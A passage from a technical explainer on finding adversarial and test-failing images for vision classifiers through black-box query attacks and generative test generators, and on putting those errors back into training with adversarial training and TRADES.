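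2. Pick a square at a random position and randomly reset the change in each of its colour channels to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next-best label, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that gradually shrink, and stop at the first error.

Each attempt uses one query. On three ordinary ImageNet networks, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the search took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average and failed on at most 0.3% of images. For the third network the median was 1, so the initial stripes alone caused an error on at least half of the images. These counts aren't comparable with those for NES, because here any wrong label counted as a success.

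Grouping the changed pixels into squares greatly reduces the number of queries needed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average for the second network rose from 73 queries to 339. They argue that squares work well because convolutional networks process images through small square filters, and a square patch covers as many complete filters as possible.

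Random search can also find errors that gradient attacks miss. Clean logit pairing, a proposed defence, left networks with misleading gradients. On an MNIST network with this defence, robust accuracy was 62.4% after one run of PGD and 6.1% after one run of Square Attack. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to do about as well. This is why AutoAttack, the standard test of robust accuracy, includes Square Attack alongside gradient attacks. For the same reason, Square Attack can still be worth running when developers have the weights.

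### Searching with labels alone

A label gives much less guidance, because almost every small change to an image leaves the label unchanged. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solves this by starting with an image that already gets a different label, such as random noise or a photograph of another class. It takes a short random step sideways, staying the same distance from the original image, and then a small step towards the original. It keeps the move if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half of the sideways moves succeed.

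The early images in this walk are not adversarial examples. In one demonstration, the walk started from a photograph of a Dalmatian, which the model correctly labeled "Dalmatian", and moved toward a picture of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the model still labeled the image "Dalmatian".

On an ImageNet network, the attack took about 1.2 million queries per image before it stopped improving. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes on the same network, but it typically changed images more. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities, although most of those images needed bigger changes.

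HopSkipJump uses the queries that the Boundary Attack wastes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start each round from an image right on the boundary and query $B$ copies of it, each nudged a distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$. They then average the directions, counting a direction as positive if the copy gets a wrong label and negative if it gets the right one:

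$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b, \qquad \phi = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if it is right.} \end{cases}$$

The average points away from the correct class. It is only meaningful near the boundary, because farther away every copy would get the same label, so the attack has to return to the boundary each time. It steps in the estimated direction, shortening the step if necessary to keep the label wrong, and then runs a binary search along the line back to the original image. *Back in Black*, a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack and made smaller changes.

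 The advantage held against several MNIST defences when both attacks had the same number of queries, according to *Back in Black* (2021).

A later method, *ADBA* (2024), saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly along either. It tries both at the same distance from the original image, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better.

Label-only attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, so their examples, like DeepFool's, usually lie just over the decision boundary. Being so close to the boundary may make them weak training data.

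### Learning how to search

Square Attack and HopSkipJump follow fixed rules written by their designers. An attack can instead learn its search strategy through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, called RLAB, in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, and also retrained classifiers on the images it found.

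RLAB divides an image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. At each step, it measures for each patch how much the correct label's probability would change if it added a distortion, such as noise or blur, or removed an earlier one. It ranks the patches by this sensitivity, and a neural network then decides how many to distort and how many to restore. The network's reward is the amount of probability that moves from the correct label to other labels, divided by the increase in the $L_2$ size of the change. Restoring patches lets the search undo early choices that turned out to be poor.

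Sarkar and colleagues report a 100% success rate with an average of 178 queries on an ImageNet network and 60 on a CIFAR-10 network, but these counts may not be comparable with those of other attacks. A 224-by-224 image has 12,544 patches, and they treat scanning them all for sensitivity as one fast operation on a graphics processor. A commercial service would probably charge for each altered copy, so a single scan could mean paying for more than 12,000 queries. RLAB also has to be trained on a model before it can attack efficiently, and it needs probabilities, so it can't attack a service that returns only labels.

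### What the queries cost

Black-box search is useful for collecting training data mainly because it works on closed systems. A company that has bought a classifier can find its errors without seeing the weights, then pass them to the supplier or use them to train a replacement. The search also works on models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, and on unusual inputs. For example, researchers evolved malicious PDF files until a malware detector classified them as benign.

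The price of finding an error depends on the attack. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues cited a Clarifai service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance. At that rate, an error would cost about 18 cents with Square Attack, which averaged 73 queries, and about $28 with NES, which had a median of 11,550. The label-only version of NES had a median of 2.7 million queries, or nearly $6,500 per error. Transferred examples are much cheaper because checking each one takes a single query, but many fail.

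When developers must pay for each query, a single round of retraining becomes even cheaper relative to adversarial training. At 73 queries per search and Clarifai's old price, the 60,000 searches for a single round would cost about $10,500, while six million for adversarial training would cost over $1 million. The second figure would probably be much higher, because each search would need more queries as the model became harder to fool. Developers who own the model pay only for computation, but they would still usually choose PGD, which needs a few dozen passes through the network, while a black-box search may need thousands.

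## How are errors found by changing an image's features rather than its pixels?

When someone writes a 5 with its top bar one pixel further to the left, some pixels flip between black and white. People still read a 5, but the change is about 32 times as large as an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. A search confined to that budget excludes such images, although ordinary handwriting routinely varies this much.

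Software engineers who test neural networks care about errors of this kind because users can run into them without any attacker. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, sort test generators into three kinds by what they alter:

- Raw input manipulation edits the pixel values of an existing image.
- Generative-model manipulation edits the internal numbers from which a generative network produces an image.
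- Model-based manipulation edits an explicit description of the image, such as the curves that make up a digit, and then draws the image again.

All three start from an image whose label they take as known, and they assume that the alteration preserves it.

### Fog, blur and neuron coverage

Raw input manipulation includes the attacks from the previous two sections, but it can also imitate real camera conditions. DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software, blurs images and adjusts their brightness to simulate rain and fog. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole image, covers part of it with a patch of random pixels, or changes random squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise.

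Many of these tools borrow their search method from fuzzing. An ordinary fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and keeps those that execute code no earlier input reached. A neural network executes much the same code for every input, so testers count neurons instead. A neuron is covered once some test input pushes its output above a set threshold. In its simplest form, coverage-guided fuzzing of a classifier works like this:

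1. Take an image from a pool of seeds and add a little fog, blur or light.
2. Run the classifier, and record an error if the label changes.
3. If the label stays the same but the image activates neurons that no earlier image activated, add it to the pool for further alteration.
4. Otherwise discard it.

If earlier images have activated 620 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a foggy image activates five more, the fuzzer keeps that image even though the classifier got it right. DeepXplore and DLFuzz use gradients, rather than random alterations, to raise both neuron coverage and the chance of an error.

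There is only weak evidence for the hope that unusual activity inside the network leads to undiscovered errors. Riccio and Tonella cite experiments in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with more errors and sometimes led to less natural images. That makes sense, since a badly corrupted image may activate unusual neurons because it resembles nothing in the training data. They also point out that the pixel-editing tools they tested either set no limit on how much an image can change or limit only each single alteration, so many alterations can add up. DeepXplore's lighting effect turned some digits into almost completely white or black squares.

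### Redrawing a digit with DeepJanus

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, avoided this by changing the shape of the digit and leaving the background alone. Their tool, DeepJanus, first converts an MNIST image from a grid of pixels into a vector drawing. A tracing program called Potrace makes every pixel black or white, removes specks, smooths the edges and fits curves to the result. Each curve is a cubic Bézier segment with a start point $p_0$, an end point $p_1$ and two control points $c_1$ and $c_2$ that pull the line towards themselves:

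$$B(t) = (1-t)^3 p_0 + 3(1-t)^2 t\, c_1 + 3(1-t)t^2 c_2 + t^3 p_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

To mutate the digit, DeepJanus picks one of these points at random and moves it a short distance (0.01 to 0.6 units in the MNIST experiments). Moving $c_1$ by 0.6 shifts the middle of the segment ($t = 1/2$) by $\tfrac{3}{8} \times 0.6 = 0.225$ and leaves the ends in place and the line smooth. DeepJanus then converts the drawing back into pixels and gives it to the classifier. One mutation is barely visible, but thousands can close the loop of a 5 until it looks like a 6.

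DeepJanus uses an evolutionary algorithm to select mutations in a population of image pairs. Each pair begins as two copies of one correctly classified seed, with a mutation applied to one copy. For every image, DeepJanus computes a margin, which is the classifier's confidence in the seed's label minus its highest confidence in any other label. The margin is positive when the classifier gives the seed's label and negative otherwise. The algorithm then scores each pair on two goals.

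The first goal is to find two images on opposite sides of the decision boundary. DeepJanus multiplies the two images' margins and looks for a small product. If the margins are 0.15 and 0.22, the product is 0.033, and mutations that bring either image closer to the boundary lower it. Once a mutation lowers the second margin to −0.05, the classifier gives the two images different labels, and DeepJanus assigns the pair the best possible score, −1. If both images end up in the wrong class, the product becomes positive again, and the search moves back toward the boundary.

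The second goal is variety. DeepJanus keeps an archive of the pairs that straddle the boundary, and it favours pairs that differ from those in the archive while their own two images stay alike:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{distance to the nearest archived pair} \;-\; k \cdot \text{distance within the pair} .$$

For MNIST, $k$ was 0.1. In early trials without the variety term, the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the boundary. If a new pair closely resembles an archived one, the algorithm keeps only the pair whose two images are more alike. It also replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that have not produced an error yet.

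DeepJanus is a black-box search that needs only the classifier's confidence scores, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 pairs and 4,000 generations, a run on 100 seeds creates roughly 400,000 new images. Its errors lie just beyond the decision boundary, as DeepFool's do, but DeepJanus reaches them by changing the handwriting.

The method also requires a good description of the input. A digit can be described as strokes and a road in a driving simulator as a curve through a few points, and DeepJanus can bend both. Riccio and Tonella found no workable description of this kind for ImageNet photographs.

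### Editing the numbers inside a generative model

A generative model learns such a description from examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a list of numbers, the latent vector, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random latent vectors into images and a second network to distinguish those images from real ones. In both, changing one latent number usually changes many pixels together, which can alter a digit's slant instead of adding noise.

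Sinvad uses a VAE. It encodes the seed, adds a random number to one element of the latent vector, decodes the result and queries the classifier. It favours changes that make an error more likely or that produce "surprising" activity, meaning neuron outputs unlike those for the training data. Feature Perturbations uses a GAN and alters the outputs of the generator's first layers rather than the latent vector. These layers control large-scale features such as an object's shape and position. The method keeps their outputs within the range seen in training, whereas Sinvad sets no such limit.

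Other tools deliberately head for another class. Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, introduced, generates an image and notes the classifier's second choice. If an image of a 5 gets "6" as its second choice, Mimicry generates a 6 as well and blends the two latent vectors,

$$w' = \kappa\, w_{5} + (1-\kappa)\, w_{6} ,$$

with a separate weight $\kappa$ for each layer of the generator. It then searches for weights that make the classifier's two confidences equal.

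HyNeA, a method of 2026, brings gradients back into the search. Weißl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, built it on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove the noise step by step until an image remains. HyNeA freezes the diffusion model and attaches a second network, copied from some of its layers, whose influence starts at zero. It then proceeds as follows:

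1. Generate an image of a chosen class, and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Compute a loss with two parts: the pixel distance between the current image and the first one, and the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label.
3. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust the second network's weights to lower the loss.
4. Generate the image again, and repeat until the classifier gives the wrong label.

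HyNeA's method resembles a targeted minimum-change attack, but it adjusts a network that steers the generator instead of editing pixels directly. On ImageNet classes, it evaluated the classifier about 17 to 25 times per error, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry, and took one to two minutes per image on average. Unlike Sinvad and DeepJanus, HyNeA requires white-box access.

### Valid images and preserved labels

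Riccio and Tonella define an image as valid if people can confidently give it one of the labels in the classifier's task. For a digit classifier, an odd-looking 5 is valid as long as people recognise a digit, but a scribble or a photograph of a car is not. A valid image may still have a different correct label from the original. If a tool turns a 5 into a perfect 6, the image is valid, but the tool wrongly records an error when the classifier answers "6".

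Such false finds can outnumber real errors even if the generator rarely changes an image's true label. Suppose a tool alters 1,000 images of a 5 and accidentally turns 50 of them into other digits. A good classifier labels those 50 correctly and mislabels 2% of the remaining 950, which is 19 images. The tool counts every label other than "5" as an error, so it reports 69 errors, of which 50 (72%) are false. If a poor classifier mislabeled 20% of the 950, the tool would report 240 errors, and only 21% would be false. The search makes false finds more common because it keeps altering an image until the classifier's label changes, and turning the image into another digit is one way to change that label.

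DeepJanus's results fit this pattern. Riccio and Tonella ran it on a classifier with 99.1% accuracy and on a badly trained one with 84.3%, and showed people 90 errors from each. People still read the seed's digit in 82 of the poor classifier's errors but in only 69 of the good one's. They were also less sure about those 69, with an average confidence of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the 82. Only one person judged each image, but a similar test with simulated cars gave an even clearer result. Of the 142 generated roads on which a well-trained steering network left the lane, only one met American guidelines on how sharply a road may bend. For a poorly trained network, 56 of 229 did.

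A false find does more damage in a training set than in a test report. Suppose the classifier gives a generated 6 a 95% probability of "6" and a 2% probability of "5". With the correct label, the loss would be 0.05 and training would hardly change the weights. With the label "5" copied from the seed, the loss is 3.9 and training shifts the weights considerably towards calling this 6 a 5. Every image in a set of found errors has a high loss, so the wrongly labelled images affect the weights as much as the correctly labelled ones. An invalid image, which shows no recognisable digit, also does harm because it teaches the network to answer "5" with confidence.

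*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) describes LATTE, a tool that moves a seed image's latent vector part of the way towards that of an image from another class and counts any changed prediction as a fault. Duan and colleagues say they treat these faults as signs of unstable decisions, not as definite mistakes. That may be reasonable for a test, but a developer cannot simply copy the seed's label to the resulting images.

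### What people saw in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often the assumption about labels holds. They compared five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Each produced 100 errors on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, and all but DeepJanus produced 20 on ImageNet. All the seeds were images of the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, pizza. The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image showed nothing of the right kind. Every survey included one very easy image to catch people who weren't paying attention.

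The first figure in the table is the percentage of images that people considered valid, excluding those on which the two assessors disagreed. The second is the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | What it edits | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
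| Sinvad | Generative model | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative model | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Explicit model | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not run |

On MNIST, the two generative tools made digits that nearly everyone could read, but over 40% of them were no longer fives. DLFuzz's faint noise kept the label in 99% of valid images. On SVHN, the five tools kept the label in only 38% of valid images on average. People agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 SVHN images showed a house number, but they read only about six of those as a 5. DeepJanus did no better, because its black-and-white tracing works for pen strokes but loses most of the content of a photograph.

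The SVHN figures probably exaggerate the problem. People read only half of DLFuzz's valid images as a 5, which is surprising because DLFuzz changes images only slightly. SVHN photographs are small and blurry and often include neighbouring digits, and the two assessors disagreed about validity on roughly a quarter to a third of the images. Some labels may have been lost because people would have misread the original photographs, but the study has no comparison with unaltered seeds. Even so, such photographs can hardly explain the whole gap between DLFuzz's 50% and Sinvad's 9%.

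The ImageNet figures rest on very few images. Sinvad's 83% is five images out of six, because the assessors disagreed on ten of its 20 images and called four of the others invalid. Feature Perturbations kept the label in all 20 of its images, but a tool that keeps the label only 86% of the time would still do so in all 20 images in about one run out of 20. The choice of class may also affect the results, since a pizza may be unusually hard to turn into anything else and a 5 may be unusually easy to turn into a 6 or a 3. The study used only one class per dataset, so it did not measure how much this matters.

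Weißl and colleagues later tested Sinvad and DeepJanus on all ten digits, along with their own tool, Mimicry. On MNIST, label preservation was 36% for Sinvad, 69% for DeepJanus and 46% for Mimicry. On SVHN, it was 13%, 33% and 24%. These figures can't directly confirm or contradict the earlier ones, because in this test the tools were searching for images halfway between two classes, which ought to be ambiguous. The sample was also small, with ten images per tool and dataset and about 20 people per dataset. Still, Sinvad's low figure on SVHN doesn't seem to be limited to the digit 5.

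Software can filter out some of the bad images, but not the ones with changed labels. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators that each train a VAE on the classifier's training data and reject any image the VAE reconstructs poorly. The validators' results matched human judgments in 78% of cases. On MNIST, they rejected most of DeepXplore's images because the background wasn't pure black, though people had no trouble with it. On ImageNet, they accepted everything, including patchworks by Sinvad in which people saw no object. They miss changed labels because the VAE reconstructs a clean 6 well even if a generator made it from a 5.

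### Whether newer generators keep the label

Each tool in the 2022 comparison had its own search method as well as its own way of making images, so the effects of the two could not be separated. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) separated them by running the same genetic algorithm on three types of generative model: VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion. For each model and task, they produced 100 starting images, kept those that the classifier labelled correctly, and mutated their latent vectors for up to 250 rounds. Two people again judged each error, and 364 people took part in total.

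The table shows how many of the 100 starting images led to an error that was valid and kept its label when the search used the larger of two mutation sizes.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The diffusion model was far better on photographs of objects and worse on digits. It had been trained on colour pictures, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that the diffusion process works poorly on small images with little variety. The search almost always found an error, so most of the images unsuitable for training were ones that people couldn't recognise or mistook for something else. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model produced errors from all 87 of its usable starting images, and 37 of those errors would make sound training data.

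Validity percentages from this benchmark aren't comparable with those from 2022, because images on which the assessors disagreed now count as failures. Rates of label preservation among valid images are more comparable. The VAE kept the label in 49% of its valid MNIST images and 31% of its valid SVHN images, compared with 58% and 9% for Sinvad, which is also built on a VAE. The 31% comes from only 26 images. The GANs and the diffusion model generate their own starting images, and the label of each is the class that the researchers requested, confirmed only by the classifier under test. Some of the labels counted as lost may therefore never have been right.

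Better images also take longer to generate. Maryam and colleagues measured about two seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the diffusion model and less than two thousandths of a second for the GAN. With 25 images per round and an average of 14 rounds, finding one error takes around 11 minutes with the diffusion model and about a second with the GAN if the images are generated one at a time.

A cheaper way to keep the label is to keep the generator close to what it draws best. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls every latent vector $w$ towards the average one, $\bar w$:

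$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1 .$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ changes nothing, while $\psi = 0.6$ moves a latent number from 2.0 above average to 1.2 above it and makes the image more typical of its class. The researchers combined this truncation with Mimicry's blending and asked two assessors whether each resulting error was still an example of the original class. On MNIST, the share of errors judged to be still in their original class rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at $\psi = 0.6$, then fell to 68% at $\psi = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 52% to 68%.

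With 25 images per setting, these increases are from 11 to 20 images and from 13 to 17, and the second could easily be chance. The MNIST images also became more alike, as the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. This is a drawback for training data, since the original training set already has plenty of typical digits. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each seed, and only as far as necessary. This kept the images varied and needed about a third as many seeds as a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6, but only 60% of the errors passed as the original class.

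HyNeA preserves labels best among the newer methods on ImageNet. In Weißl and colleagues' survey, people said the original class was still present in 79% of its images, compared with 46% for the diffusion version of Maryam and colleagues' generator and 29% for Mimicry. HyNeA's loss explicitly penalises moving away from the original image, which probably explains much of the difference. The survey had only 20 valid respondents, who saw 20 images by HyNeA and just four by Maryam and colleagues' generator. Respondents were also given the class name and asked whether the class was present, with "unsure" as a third option. This is easier than the task in the 2022 study, where people had to say which of ten digits an image showed.

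## How are the errors put back into training?

A developer who has collected adversarial examples must decide whether to start retraining from the old weights, what other data to include, and whether to search for new adversarial examples afterward.

### One round of retraining

A single round usually takes one of three forms, which Durán and Felderer (2022) compared in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*:

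- **From scratch on the enlarged dataset.** The developer adds the errors to the original training data and trains a new network from random weights.
- **From the existing weights on the enlarged dataset.** The data are the same, but training continues from the network that made the errors.
- **From the existing weights on the errors alone.** Training continues from the same network, without the original data.

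Training from scratch takes at least as much computation as the original training. The errors also come from a network that the developer is about to discard. The new network will have its own weak points, and it might have avoided some of the collected errors without being trained on them.

Continuing from the existing weights is faster than training from scratch, since the network already classifies most of the data correctly. But the network may change too little, fitting the collected errors through small local adjustments while keeping the fragile features that caused them.

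Training only on the errors is fastest, but the network may get worse on ordinary inputs because nothing in the data preserves what it learned before. Wrong labels also do more damage. If 500 of 5,000 errors are mislabeled, they make up 10% of this training set, but only 1.4% of an enlarged set of 36,366 images.

Durán and Felderer tried all three on photographs of German traffic signs and of natural scenes, adding 5,000 FGSM images for the signs and 3,000 for the scenes. The table gives the best accuracy on a test set that contains each image twice, once unaltered and once altered with FGSM.

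| Training | Traffic signs | Natural scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 58.9% | 47.7% |
| From scratch, enlarged dataset | 96.7% | 71.5% |
| Existing weights, enlarged dataset | 95.3% | 69.5% |
| Existing weights, errors alone | 89.8% | 64.8% |

One recommended approach is to start from the existing weights and retrain on the dataset enlarged with the errors. On traffic signs, this reached 95.3% with 14,400 of the 36,366 images when the images most unlike the earlier training data came first. With 5,000 images it reached 86.0%, and retraining on the errors alone was the better choice for a very short retraining.

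These figures are weak evidence about robustness because Durán and Felderer made the altered test images before retraining, so nobody attacked the retrained networks. For each setting, they also picked whichever of 20 training runs scored best on the test set, which makes every figure somewhat optimistic.

### Repeating the round

A developer can also search the retrained network for new errors and retrain again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built this loop into a testing tool, *RobOT*. It adds each new batch of errors to the dataset, retrains, and stops when accuracy under attack on separate validation images reaches a target. Wang and colleagues warn that a retrained network may be no more robust than before, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software normally improves the program.

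RobOT also measures how useful each error is likely to be. The loss alone is a poor measure, because some seeds produce high losses much more easily than others. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate how much higher the loss could still go around the same seed. For an $L_\infty$ budget, with $r$ as the change made so far and $g$ as the gradient of the loss at the altered image, the estimate is

$$c = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - r \cdot g = \sum_i |g_i|\,\big(\epsilon - r_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

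Each term is the loss that one pixel value could add by moving to its limit. If $c$ is close to zero, more small steps in the search would barely increase the loss.

### The min-max objective

RobOT retrains the network between searches, while adversarial training runs a search before every weight update. Mądry and colleagues expressed its aim as a single formula. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training inputs. They replaced the loss at each input with the highest loss anywhere within the budget:

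$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+r, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's.

When the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a classifier can choose a wrong label only if it gives the correct one a probability of 50% or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. So if the highest loss within the budget around an image is below 0.69, no permitted change can make the classifier mislabel it. But PGD finds only a lower bound on the highest loss, so a low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee that every permitted change will leave the label correct.

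Mądry and colleagues' training loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. For each image, run PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the altered images and return to step 1.

The search has to run again after each update because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier gives one pixel value a weight of +0.01. An attacker darkens that pixel in cat pictures and brightens it in dog pictures. If the developer stores these pictures and keeps training on them, a dark value there becomes evidence for "cat", and the weight may drop to −0.01. The stored pictures are then easier to classify than the originals, and the attacker can reverse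 the changes. A developer who keeps searching will find the reversed changes too, and training will push the weight towards zero, where neither change has any effect.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The lowest score an attacker can give a cat picture is

$$s(x) - \epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_m|),$$

so adversarial training penalises the total size of the weights directly. A neural network has no such formula, and training has to rely on a search.

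That search maximises the loss, but the change with the highest loss may not cause an error. Cevher (2023) gives an example in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a university lecture. Suppose one change to a picture of a dog leaves 49% on "dog" and 51% on "cat", while another leaves 26% on "dog" and spreads the rest almost evenly over three other labels. The second change has the higher loss, 1.35 against 0.71, but only the first causes an error. A method called BETA avoids this problem by running a separate search for each wrong label and comparing the network's raw scores directly. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, the best robust accuracy under a strengthened PGD attack was 44.3% for training with BETA and 44.4% for training with PGD, using ten steps in each case, so the flaw seems to make little difference to the best robustness that training reaches.

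### Why the gradient at the found example works

Step 3 of the loop treats the altered image as an ordinary training image. But the perturbation depends on the weights, so it isn't obvious that this gives the right gradient for the whole objective. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. If exactly one perturbation $r^*$ gives the highest loss, then, under some smoothness conditions,

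$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+r, y) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x+r^*, y).$$

For example, the function $\theta r - r^2/2$ is highest at $r = \theta$, where it equals $\theta^2/2$. At $\theta = 3$ the maximum is 4.5. If $\theta$ rises to 3.1 and $r$ stays at 3, the function equals 4.8. Moving $r$ to its new best value of 3.1 raises this only to 4.805. Adjusting $r$ makes almost no difference close to a maximum, so the slope in $\theta$ with $r$ fixed is the correct slope for the maximum.

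*Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) reduces the theorem to two steps, finding the maximiser and then taking the ordinary gradient there. These steps also work for other robust training objectives.

Adversarial training of neural networks doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Many networks contain units whose output has kinks, so the loss has no slope at some weights. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on such a point. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the highest loss, but PGD stops at local maxima. They argue that the update still lowers the loss at the example PGD found, which is progress if that example fools the network. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to an inexact search, and relies on the good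 results in practice.

Ties between perturbations are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved it in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher gives a simple counterexample in which the worst-case loss is the largest value of $\theta r$ for $r$ between −1 and 1, which is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $r$ is a maximiser. The gradient at $r = 1$ is 1, so the update lowers $\theta$ below zero, and $|\theta|$ goes up. Mądry and colleagues had shown that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it, but at a kink like this one both directions can raise it.

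Latorre and colleagues proposed finding several perturbations that maximise the loss, then looking for an update that reduces the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with the most common building blocks (ReLU units and batch normalisation), a result they say current theory can't explain. The case for using the gradient at a single PGD example is therefore mostly empirical.

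### Mixing in unaltered inputs, and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. A developer who also cares about clean accuracy can combine the two losses:

$$\alpha\, J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(\theta, x+r, y).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary training, $\alpha = 0$ gives Mądry and colleagues' version, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the equal mix that Goodfellow and colleagues used.

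TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides the problem differently. A classifier can fail on an input in two ways: it gets the unaltered input wrong, or it gets it right but a permitted change flips the label. So

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under PGD with 20 steps, the clean error is 12.7%, the boundary error 41.5% and the total 54.2%. Errors are counts and have no useful slope, so TRADES replaces each part with a smooth quantity. The usual loss stands in for the clean error. For the boundary error, TRADES measures how far a perturbation can move the network's probabilities $p$ away from those for the unaltered input:

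$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+r)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a two-class network gives a cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and its altered copy 60%. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence term is about twice as large as the clean loss, and with $\beta = 5$ it is nearly eleven times as large.

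The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily inconsistent answers are penalized. At $\beta = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows, training more strongly favors steady answers across the whole budget, even if the network gets more unaltered images wrong. The first term is still necessary because a network that gave every image the same probabilities would have zero divergence.

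The second term doesn't use the correct label. If the network classifies an unaltered cat as a dog, that term is lower when the network classifies the altered copies as dogs too, and only the first term corrects the mistake. The mixed loss uses the correct label for both the unaltered and the altered image.

### What the search costs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation in one training iteration with TRADES and a ten-step attack. Their unit is a forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about one unit if it computes only the gradient for the image, and two if it also computes the gradient for the weights.

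| Part of the iteration | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each one forward pass and one image-only backward pass | 20 |
| Output for the unaltered images, which the attack uses for comparison | 1 |
| Outputs for the unaltered and altered images in the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights, through both sets of images | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

An ordinary iteration takes three units of compute, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, so the total is nine times as much. By the same count, PGD training without TRADES would take 23 units with ten steps, about 7.7 times as much as an ordinary iteration, and 17 units with seven steps, about 5.7 times as much.

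### Free and fast adversarial training

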